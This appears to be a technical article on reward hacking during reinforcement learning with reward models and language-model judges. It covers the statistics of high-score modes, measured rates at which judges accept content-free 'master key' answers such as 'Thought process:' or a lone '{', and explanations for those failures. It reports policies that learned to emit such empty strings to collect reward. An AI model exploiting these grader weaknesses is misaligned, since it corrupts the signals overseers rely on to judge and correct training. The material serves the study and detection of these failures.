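# Separate high-score groups in reward model and language-model judge scores during reinforcement learning

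## Learned graders and the shape of their scores

In reinforcement learning from a learned grader, a model called the *learned grader* scores the responses of the language model being trained, called the *policy*. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use this method for judgments that no simple program can make, such as how helpful a reply is, how good an essay is, or whether a free-form solution is equivalent to the textbook's. Most grader mistakes are small and scattered, but occasionally a grader scores one narrow kind of response, such as one with an odd format or a stock phrase, far above its quality. If the policy comes to produce that kind of response often, its scores split into two groups.

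### One training step

For a single prompt, such as a school maths problem, the policy generates several responses, sampling at random so that they differ. The grader scores each response. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced the now common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), describes a run with 64 responses per question and one update after each round of sampling. GRPO does not feed the raw score to the optimizer. It compares each response with the others written for the same prompt:

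$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $A_i$ is the *group-normalized advantage*. Every token of the response receives the same $A_i$. The training update pushes the response's probability up if $A_i$ is positive and down if it is negative.

Suppose seven of eight responses score 1 and the other scores 9. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.65, so the response that scored 9 has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. If it had scored 90, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the outlier's distance from the mean. Adding a constant to all eight scores also leaves the advantages unchanged. If all eight scores are equal, there is no difference to learn from, so the prompt contributes nothing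 to the update.

Describing such training also requires the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started. Each response that the trained policy writes has one probability under the trained policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. For example, if a certain kind of response goes from 2% of the output to 98%, and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 3.7 in natural-log units.

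*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) estimates the divergence in this way, on the policy's own samples, and reports that the grader's score rose roughly in a straight line with its square root. Many training objectives also charge the policy for the distance. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard form:

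$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference policy (usually the starting one) and $\beta$ the price of moving away from it. The price is optional. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many GRPO implementations set $\beta$ to zero, and then the objective contains nothing that holds the policy near its starting point.

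### Two kinds of grader

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides graders into discriminative models, or *reward models*, which output only a number, and generative models, or *judges*, which write text that contains the score. Some graders fall between the two because they write a critique and then output a number, but the two types have very different score scales.

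A reward model is usually a language model with its last part swapped out. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design: a small linear layer takes the model's final hidden state, its internal summary of the text, and turns it into one number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

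$$P(1 > 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 1 point therefore means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score leaves the reward model exactly as good as before, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The scale also has no upper limit. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, notes that scores should in principle be close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but usually are not. Calling a score high requires *reference scores*, the scores that the same grader gives to the starting policy's responses on the same prompts.

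A judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and returns a verdict or a grade. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest kind, which receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response and outputs YES or NO. Training converts this output to a reward of 1 or 0. Other judges give a grade from 1 to 5. A rubric-based judge decides whether the response meets each criterion in a weighted list, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The science rubrics in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had between 6 and 11 criteria.

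All of these scales have a maximum, so an overrated kind of response collects at or near the top, along with responses that deserve those scores. With rubric totals, if one criterion carries half of the total weight, responses that meet it will tend to score well above those that fail it, and the histogram will show two peaks even when the judge has made no mistakes.

### Proxy score and gold label

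Whichever grader produces it, the number that training raises is a *proxy score*, a stand-in for quality, which nobody can measure directly. Wang and colleagues write $r^{\star}$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and call the difference $r^{\star} - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. This difference is hard to interpret when one of the two scales has an arbitrary zero. Under their other criterion, which avoids this problem, a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the true objective.

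Researchers compare the proxy score with a *gold label*, a more trustworthy measure that is not used as the training reward, such as a human rating, a set of software tests, or a stronger and slower grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that ran training against judges with known biases, such as favouring particular wording or responses that praise themselves. After a certain step, the proxy score kept rising while the "clean" reward, which served as the gold label, fell or levelled off. (Gradual overoptimization also makes the two diverge, but more smoothly.) For two of the biases, no hacking appeared in at least one domain, which the paper tentatively attributes to how rarely the policy produced the behaviour there.

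A gold label has to measure what went wrong. In the same experiments, hacking reduced models' performance in the domain they were trained on, but some of the affected models lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard might have concluded that those models were fine.

### The high-score mode

The split in the scores has a simple mathematical form. Let $p(r)$ be the distribution of proxy scores over the policy's responses. Then

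$$p(r) = (1 - w)\,f(r) + w\,h(r)$$

where $f$ is the distribution of scores for ordinary responses, $h$ is the distribution for the separate group, and $w$ is the *mode weight*, the share of responses that belong to the group. The group itself is the *high-score mode*. Statisticians use "mode" for any peak in a distribution. Here it means the set of responses behind the peak, which exists even when it is too small to form a visible one.

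Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary scores have a mean of 0, the high-score mode has a mean of 6, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy has written 1,000 responses.

| Mode weight $w$ | Responses around 0 | Responses around 6 | Mean of all scores | Standard deviation | What the histogram looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 980 | 20 | 0.12 | 1.31 | One hump, with a speck far to the right |
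| 0.40 | 600 | 400 | 2.40 | 3.10 | Two humps and a nearly empty stretch between them |
| 0.98 | 20 | 980 | 5.88 | 1.31 | One hump, with a speck far to the left |

At 0.98 the scores effectively form one peak again, with exactly the same spread as at 0.02. Someone who opens the logs at that point and looks only at the shape will find nothing odd. However, the peak is now around 6, while the reference scores are around 0. Because the zero on a reward model's scale is arbitrary, a reader needs the reference scores to notice the difference.

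The KL-penalized objective alone can produce the shift from the first row to the last. Its ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that this turns a mixture of two normal distributions into another such mixture with new weights. When the two spreads are equal, the odds of belonging to the higher group are multiplied by $\exp(d/\beta)$, where $d$ is the distance between the means. With the numbers above, $d$ is 6 and the higher group's starting weight is 0.02. Its weight becomes 0.40 when $\beta$ is 1.72 and 0.98 when $\beta$ is 0.77, so reducing $\beta$ by slightly more than half takes the policy's scores from two clear humps to one. Both humps also move right by $1/\beta$, which the table leaves out.

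However, two humps in the score distribution do not prove a flaw. Faria and Smith also sampled 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems from a model before any reinforcement learning, and scored them with a reward model. They fitted a mixture of two normals to the scores for each prompt, and report that the two-humped pattern appeared with all three reward models they used. They suspect the cause is the Bradley–Terry objective, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. If they are right, the upper hump is just the responses that the reward model scores as good, and it was there before any policy could have exploited the reward model.

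### When the grader only answers yes or no

The histogram is useless for a yes/no judge. Every score is 0 or 1, so the histogram has two spikes before, during and after training, whether or not anything is wrong. Only the heights of the spikes can change, and they show just the acceptance rate.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a policy is improving. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of ordinary responses, all the ones it accepts are correct, and it also accepts 90% of the responses in some worthless group. As that group's share of all responses (the mode weight) rises from 0.02 to 0.40 to 0.98, the acceptance rate rises from 31% to 54% to 89%. A policy that was steadily getting better at the task could produce the same acceptance rates. Gold labels distinguish the two cases because they make it possible to compute the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong or empty answers that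 the judge accepts as correct. In this example it rises from 2.5% to 44% to 89%, whereas with real improvement it would stay near zero.

There is also a way to get a continuous scale back. Before a judge prints its verdict it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Xie and colleagues take the gap

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

which equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A gap of 1 and a gap of 9 both give the verdict "yes", but they are far apart on a histogram of $\Delta$, and the mixture formula applies to that histogram just as it does to a reward model's scores. Xie and colleagues also pass the gap through the sigmoid function to get a soft score between 0 and 1. That is handy as a reward and poor for this kind of display, since it squeezes every confident "yes" into a sliver just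 below 1.

The logit gap measures how strongly the judge favors a verdict, but the judge can strongly favor a wrong one. On a set of science questions, Xie and colleagues compared a small judge (1.7 billion parameters) with labels from the larger model GPT-4o. The judge's written verdicts had an agreement score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.443, and its logit gaps scored 0.449. The finer scale barely improved agreement here, though it helped the same judge substantially on another dataset.

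When a policy exploits its judge, the side effects are sometimes easier to see than the scores. Zhao and colleagues discovered this kind of exploit when a training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL divergence shot up. By then the policy was writing only bare openers such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them. Zhao and colleagues call such content-free answers *master keys*. Response length and KL divergence are easy to log, and both differed sharply from those in a healthy run.

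### Groups that have earned their scores

Real progress can also produce a new group of high scores just as suddenly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small model on a family of programming puzzles in a made-up language. The starting model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test passed, training rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did. Then the model found the key strategy, and the pass rate rose to nearly 100%.

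A plot of that run's scores would go through the same stages as the table above: a speck, then two groups, then one. The improvement is credible because the scores came from running the programs on test cases, which stock phrases cannot pass. The same curve from a learned grader would not show whether the improvement was real.

A grader's internal representations may help separate exploits from normal responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examined those of a reward model called InfoRM, on 15 datasets and with four language models. Responses that exploited the reward model lay far outside the cluster formed by the starting policy's responses, while normal responses from trained policies stayed close to it. The result was consistent, but it covers only one reward model design. It is less clear how the method would handle a policy like the one in the puzzle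 experiment, whose correct solutions were also unlike anything the starting model had written.

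## Why language-model judges accept empty or content-free answers

Many language-model judges mark a response that consists only of a colon as correct, even when they have a reference answer, such as "18", to compare it with. Some do this on most of the questions in a dataset. Researchers have measured this behaviour thoroughly and know several ways to raise or lower it, but its causes are less clear.

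### How often judges accept master keys

After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues measured how often judges accept content-free answers. They gave judges a question, its reference answer and, in place of a real response, one of ten "master keys". Four of the keys are symbols: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". None of the keys contains an answer, so the acceptance rate is the false positive rate, and nobody has to label the responses.

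The questions came from five datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school maths problems, MATH has 5,000 high-school problems, and AIME has 933 olympiad-level competition problems. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover general knowledge and reasoning, often with long reference answers. Each judge gave 182,520 verdicts. General-purpose judges received a prompt with instructions to answer YES or NO without explanation, and to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Judges fine-tuned for grading used their own prompts.

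Zhao and colleagues trained two of the twelve judges, the Master-RMs, to reject such answers, and these two accepted almost none. The table gives average false positive rates, in percent, for the other ten. "Worst" is the highest rate for any one key on any one dataset.

| Judge | All | Worst | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
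| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude-4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 14.3 | 54.1 | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |
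| General-Verifier (fine-tuned) | 9.7 | 87.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The overall averages are a poor guide to any particular use. GPT-4o and Claude-4 look about equally safe on average, but GPT-4o did worst on grade-school problems and Claude-4 did worst on olympiad problems. Acceptance rates vary even more by key. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. The worst rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy needs only one working key that it sometimes produces.

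A judge's accuracy on real responses does not reveal the problem either. Zhao and colleagues labelled 500 real responses by hand and measured each judge's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.80, yet the 72B model accepted master keys five times as often. Presumably nearly all the wrong responses in such a test contain a definite wrong answer, and a judge that is good at noticing that 17 is not 18 can still miss that a response contains no number.

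Accepting empty answers may be an extreme form of a judge's broader tendency to accept answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that model-based graders lean towards accepting. In one of those studies, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, which in another study accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

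### Stray symbols and gibberish

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, came across similar flaws independently. A policy they were training against a small fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, had begun to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of meaningless text. They turned these and eleven other kinds of bad answer into a test on 471 maths problems. Some of the other kinds do have content of a sort, such as an assertion that the answer is correct. For the two that have none, the false positive rates in percent were:

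| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Most judges rejected a string of 1,000 random characters more reliably than they rejected a lone symbol. Specialising in maths made judges worse. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted lone symbols on 18.9% of problems, while the general model of the same size and family accepted them on 0.4%.

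That 0.4% is hard to reconcile with the 66.8% that Zhao and colleagues report for the same Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts most likely explain the difference. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose judges the reference answer and the response but not the question, and explicitly told them to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. Zhao and colleagues' prompt also asked the judge to reject unclear solutions, so the missing question is the more interesting difference.

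### Judges from 2026

The judges in both tables are old. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) audited newer ones in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to prepare for a study of which flaws policies exploit first. They took one string from each of Huang and colleagues' 13 kinds, added "Thought process:" as a fourteenth, and tried them all on the same 471 problems.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a fake system notice on 0.6%, so its weakness was essentially limited to one string. Qwen3.8-27B had no comparable weakness. Its highest acceptance rate for any string was 1.5%, for "Thought process:".

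This is an improvement over the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 figures, but two models from one developer are a small sample. Lyu and colleagues also tested them with thinking switched off, on maths only, and with a prompt that omits the question. The jump from 3.2% to 84.7% within one judge shows the risk of testing only a handful of strings, because an audit that omitted "{" would have found almost no problem with Qwen3.6.

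Prompt wording still affects how current models judge ordinary answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a base prompt with a shorter and a longer one. The longer prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, mainly because the judge switched many verdicts from true to false. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.1%, but it also became stricter, with 6.1% of its verdicts changing from true to false and 1.2% from false to true. A false positive rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

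Some researchers now routinely test graders on empty answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes tests of its answer grader, gpt-oss-20b, on 70 empty answers and on near misses, such as integers that are off by one. The grader's instructions also state that a correct argument elsewhere cannot make up for a wrong final answer.

### Larger judges are not reliably safer

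Zhao and colleagues repeated their measurement with seven Qwen2.5 judges, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate was lowest for the smallest judge, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was the same on all five datasets.

The smallest judge's low rate of accepting these answers is weak evidence of reliability, because its agreement with human labels was only 0.10. Among the usable judges, the 14-billion-parameter model did well on both acceptance rate and agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model compares strings literally, the next two detect rough similarity without checking it, and the middle sizes make a proper comparison. They think the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference.

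Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in the same model family. Averaged over all 13 kinds of bad answer, the false positive rate was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion, so it fell with size except for a small rise at 32 billion. These judges did not receive the question and had nothing to solve, so the difference fits Zhao and colleagues' guess about large models. The support is weak, though, because the bad answers and the rest of the prompt also differed.

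### Step-by-step judging, voting and removing the question

Zhao and colleagues then tried two changes to the judging procedure. In the first, the judge reasoned step by step before each of five verdicts, and the majority decided the result. In the second, the judge again gave a single one-word verdict, but the prompt omitted the question. The table shows the average false positive rates in percent.

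| Dataset | 72B, standard | 72B, steps and votes | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, steps and votes | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
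| All five | 66.8 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 1.9 |

Reasoning and voting helped Qwen2.5-72B on general questions but made it slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. Qwen2.5-7B had been one of the safer judges, but its average acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The two Llama-3 judges mostly improved. On AIME, the smaller one had accepted each key at least 67.7% of the time, but with reasoning and voting it accepted each at most 11.0% of the time. The larger one got worse on GSM8K, where its average rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

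Zhao and colleagues changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Voting alone is unlikely to explain much. If a judge accepts a key on a given question with probability 0.7, at least three of five independent votes will accept it with probability 0.84; if the judge accepts it with probability 0.3, that falls to 0.16. Voting therefore makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, which does not help when that verdict is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also sampled with little randomness, so the five verdicts probably agreed most of the time. Using several different judges would not necessarily fix this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

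Huang and colleagues argue that if a judge does any reasoning before its verdict, a bad answer can mislead it. Their evidence is xVerify, a small model fine-tuned to output only "Correct" or "Incorrect", which accepted each kind of bad answer at most 1.1% of the time. But Zhao and colleagues also used a one-word verdict in their standard prompt, and the Llama-3 judges still accepted most master keys, so short output cannot explain xVerify's resistance to bad answers.

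Huang and colleagues' other suggestion, that training on labelled verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features, seems more plausible. Multi-sub RM was also trained this way, on 160,000 examples, and accepted few master keys. However, fine-tuning does not guarantee this result, as General-Verifier's 87.0% shows. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B did worse than the model it came from, averaging 18.8% against 12.3%, although its prompt included the question and the original model's did not.

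Removing the question had the largest effect. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for master keys fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for maths, but warn that on general questions a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt doesn't always fix the problem, even for maths. Lyu and colleagues also left it out, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of their problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. With Zhao and colleagues' no-question prompt, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" on at most 12.1% of any dataset. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues allowed only one word of output, while Lyu and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens. Letting the judge write more may explain the higher acceptance rates, since it did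 so badly when it reasoned step by step, but nobody has tested that separately.

### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves, compare their own answer with the reference instead of the response, and return yes when the two match. They propose this because they occasionally saw Claude-4 do it and because removing the question greatly lowered the false positive rate.

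Their step-by-step results also support this explanation. A judge that accepts whenever its own solution matches the reference should accept less often as the problems get harder. Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rates were 87.6% on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME, which look a lot like the shares of problems a model of that size can solve. The other three judges' rates fall in the same order. Llama-3-8B has the steepest drop among the three, from 77.9% to 42.5% to about 8%.

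Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show more directly that judges bring in their own answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, they replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the reference supplied. Under that rule, a response that matched the wrong reference should be marked correct and one with the true answer incorrect, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge instead would get every verdict wrong.

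Qwen2.5-72B's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 92.7% with the original references to 35.1% with randomly chosen wrong ones. When Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference, the accuracy gap between original and altered references almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges could follow the grading procedure but tended not to when the reference contradicted their own answers. Larger models were no better, although GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same science questions. Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points with thinking and 49.3 without.

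The experiment used full-sentence responses, and the judge typically erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. This supports half of the explanation, that the judge's own answer influences its decision, but does not show whether the judge also fails to notice when a response is empty.

Several results do not fit the explanation that judges accept content-free answers when they can solve the question themselves. With one-word verdicts, Llama-3-70B accepted master keys on 89.1% of AIME questions, more than on GSM8K. A model of that generation is unlikely to have solved about 90% of olympiad-level problems without writing anything down. Claude-4 also accepted more on AIME than on GSM8K, though a judge that accepts what it can solve should accept more on the easier GSM8K. General-Verifier's prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question. Qwen3.6 accepted "{" on 84.7% of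 problems without receiving the question, so it could not have solved them.

### Does the judge fill in the missing answer?

Another possibility is that the judge treats an empty response as if it contained the right answer. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the response was "{". R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted the response. Its written reasoning described "{" as a set containing only 0.3, then concluded that such a set can stand for 0.3. The second step was mostly reasonable, but the first was wrong because the response did not contain 0.3.

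In this example the 0.3 could have come from the reference or from the judge's own arithmetic. With no question in the prompt, it could only have come from the reference. Filling in the answer from the reference is therefore a natural explanation for why Qwen3.6 and Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{", although Lyu and colleagues do not show what those judges wrote. It may also explain why Qwen3.6 accepted "{" so much more often than "Thought process:", though this is a guess. An opening brace looks like the start of a set or a formula, so a judge could take it for an answer that was cut off, while a heading offers less to complete.

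Filling in does not explain every case either. Huang and colleagues also print one in which the judge copied out a long string of random characters, ended its reasoning without comparing anything, and declared the two answers equivalent.

A variation on Lee and colleagues' experiment could distinguish between these two explanations by giving the judge a question it can answer, a wrong reference and an empty response. A judge that solves the problem itself should reject the response, because its solution will conflict with the reference, while a judge that fills in the missing answer from the reference should accept it.

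### Does the verdict depend on one internal state?

The remaining explanation concerns how a one-word verdict comes about. Just before the verdict, the model has summarised the whole prompt in a list of numbers called a hidden state, $h$. It computes the score of each possible next word from $h$, so that the judge prefers yes to no when

$$(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h > 0$$

where $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the model's fixed weights for the two words. The left-hand side is the logit gap $\Delta$ from the previous section. Anything in the prompt that shifts $h$ in the right direction makes yes more likely, whether or not it has to do with correctness. A confident reference answer or a familiar opening phrase might be enough if the response contains nothing that pushes the other way.

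Experiments confirm that this state, or earlier versions of it, encodes the judgment. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) distinguished correct from incorrect answers using a single direction in the final hidden state before the verdict. This direction was the difference between the average states for correct and incorrect answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) altered a judge's internal state partway through its computation. From a certain layer onwards, the alteration reliably flipped the verdict, so by then the state contained enough information to determine it.

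*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that similar internal states predict which verdicts will change when two responses swap places in the prompt. This correlation does not establish that the judge uses the information, but it suggests that something other than quality, in this case position, affects the state from which the verdict comes.

A judge's first word is sometimes not a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges would not have begun their output with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with fewer than 3% for the two other judges tested. When the Qwen3 judges were forced to choose at that point, they picked whichever response came first. A yes/no judge forced to answer immediately might also fall back on a default, and if that default were yes, it would accept empty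 answers.

These experiments help explain where a verdict comes from, but not why an empty response would shift the judge's state towards yes. The explanation also applies mainly to judges that give their verdict immediately. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that when a judge reasons first, the reasoning text usually already contains the decision, and the final word only copies it. For the step-by-step judges that accepted over 80% of master keys on GSM8K, the error would therefore have to be in the reasoning, where a reader can look for it.

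## Why scalar reward models give extreme scores to unfamiliar text

Unlike a language-model judge, a scalar reward model has no maximum score, so it can score nonsense far above any real answer. This can happen because the training loss constrains scores only on the kinds of text that annotators compared.

### A loss without a ceiling

For each pair of responses that annotators compared, the standard loss follows from the Bradley–Terry formula:

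$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one −3, the gap is 5 and the loss is 0.0067. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the loss. The table shows how the loss depends on the gap. The last column is the slope, or how fast the loss falls as the gap widens.

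| Gap | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses from 0 to 5 lowers the loss by 0.686, and widening it from 5 to 10 lowers it by only 0.0067. But if annotators always prefer the same response, a wider gap always lowers the loss further. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularization beyond this loss. Short training usually keeps the gaps moderate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of chat models, describes a single pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting.

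Disagreement among annotators also limits the gap. If they prefer one kind of response to another 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A gap of 10 would raise the average loss from 0.33 to 1.00, because one time in ten the reward model would assign almost no probability to the annotator's choice. Real preferences are noisy enough for this to matter. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of the held-out pairs from Meta's own helpfulness data.

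All these limits apply only to text like the responses in the training pairs. The loss has no term for other text, so the score of a very different text is a by-product of what the network learned from the pairs.

Even on familiar text, the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. A response that scores 7 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 4 on another. Score levels also differ greatly between reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score the same large set of one-token answers to one question. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to +16.6.

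### From hidden state to score

The linear layer that turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score is a fixed list of weights $w$, the *readout vector*, and the score is a dot product:

$$r = w \cdot h = \|w\| \, \|h\| \cos\psi$$

Here $\|w\|$ and $\|h\|$ are the lengths (norms) of the two vectors, and $\psi$ is the angle between them. If $w$ has length 1, $h$ has length 20 and the cosine is 0.3, the score is 6. Tripling the length of $h$ without changing its direction raises the score to 18, and at that length a cosine of −0.3 would give −18. A long hidden state can therefore produce an extreme score, and its direction determines whether that score is high or low.

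Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how these quantities change during training. They trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons. The readout vector started with a length of about 1 and still had a length of about 1 at the end. Its gradient explains why:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -\sigma(-\Delta r)\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

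where $\Delta r$ is the score gap. At the start of training, the two hidden states are close together, so the second factor is small. Once they have moved apart, the gap is wide and the first factor is small. Most of the widening therefore has to come from the hidden states.

The measurements support this. The mean and variance of the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses both grew throughout training. The distribution also became more skewed to the right, with some pairs much further apart than most. Hong and colleagues argue that this growing spread in the norms of hidden states is the main reason reward models fail on new data.

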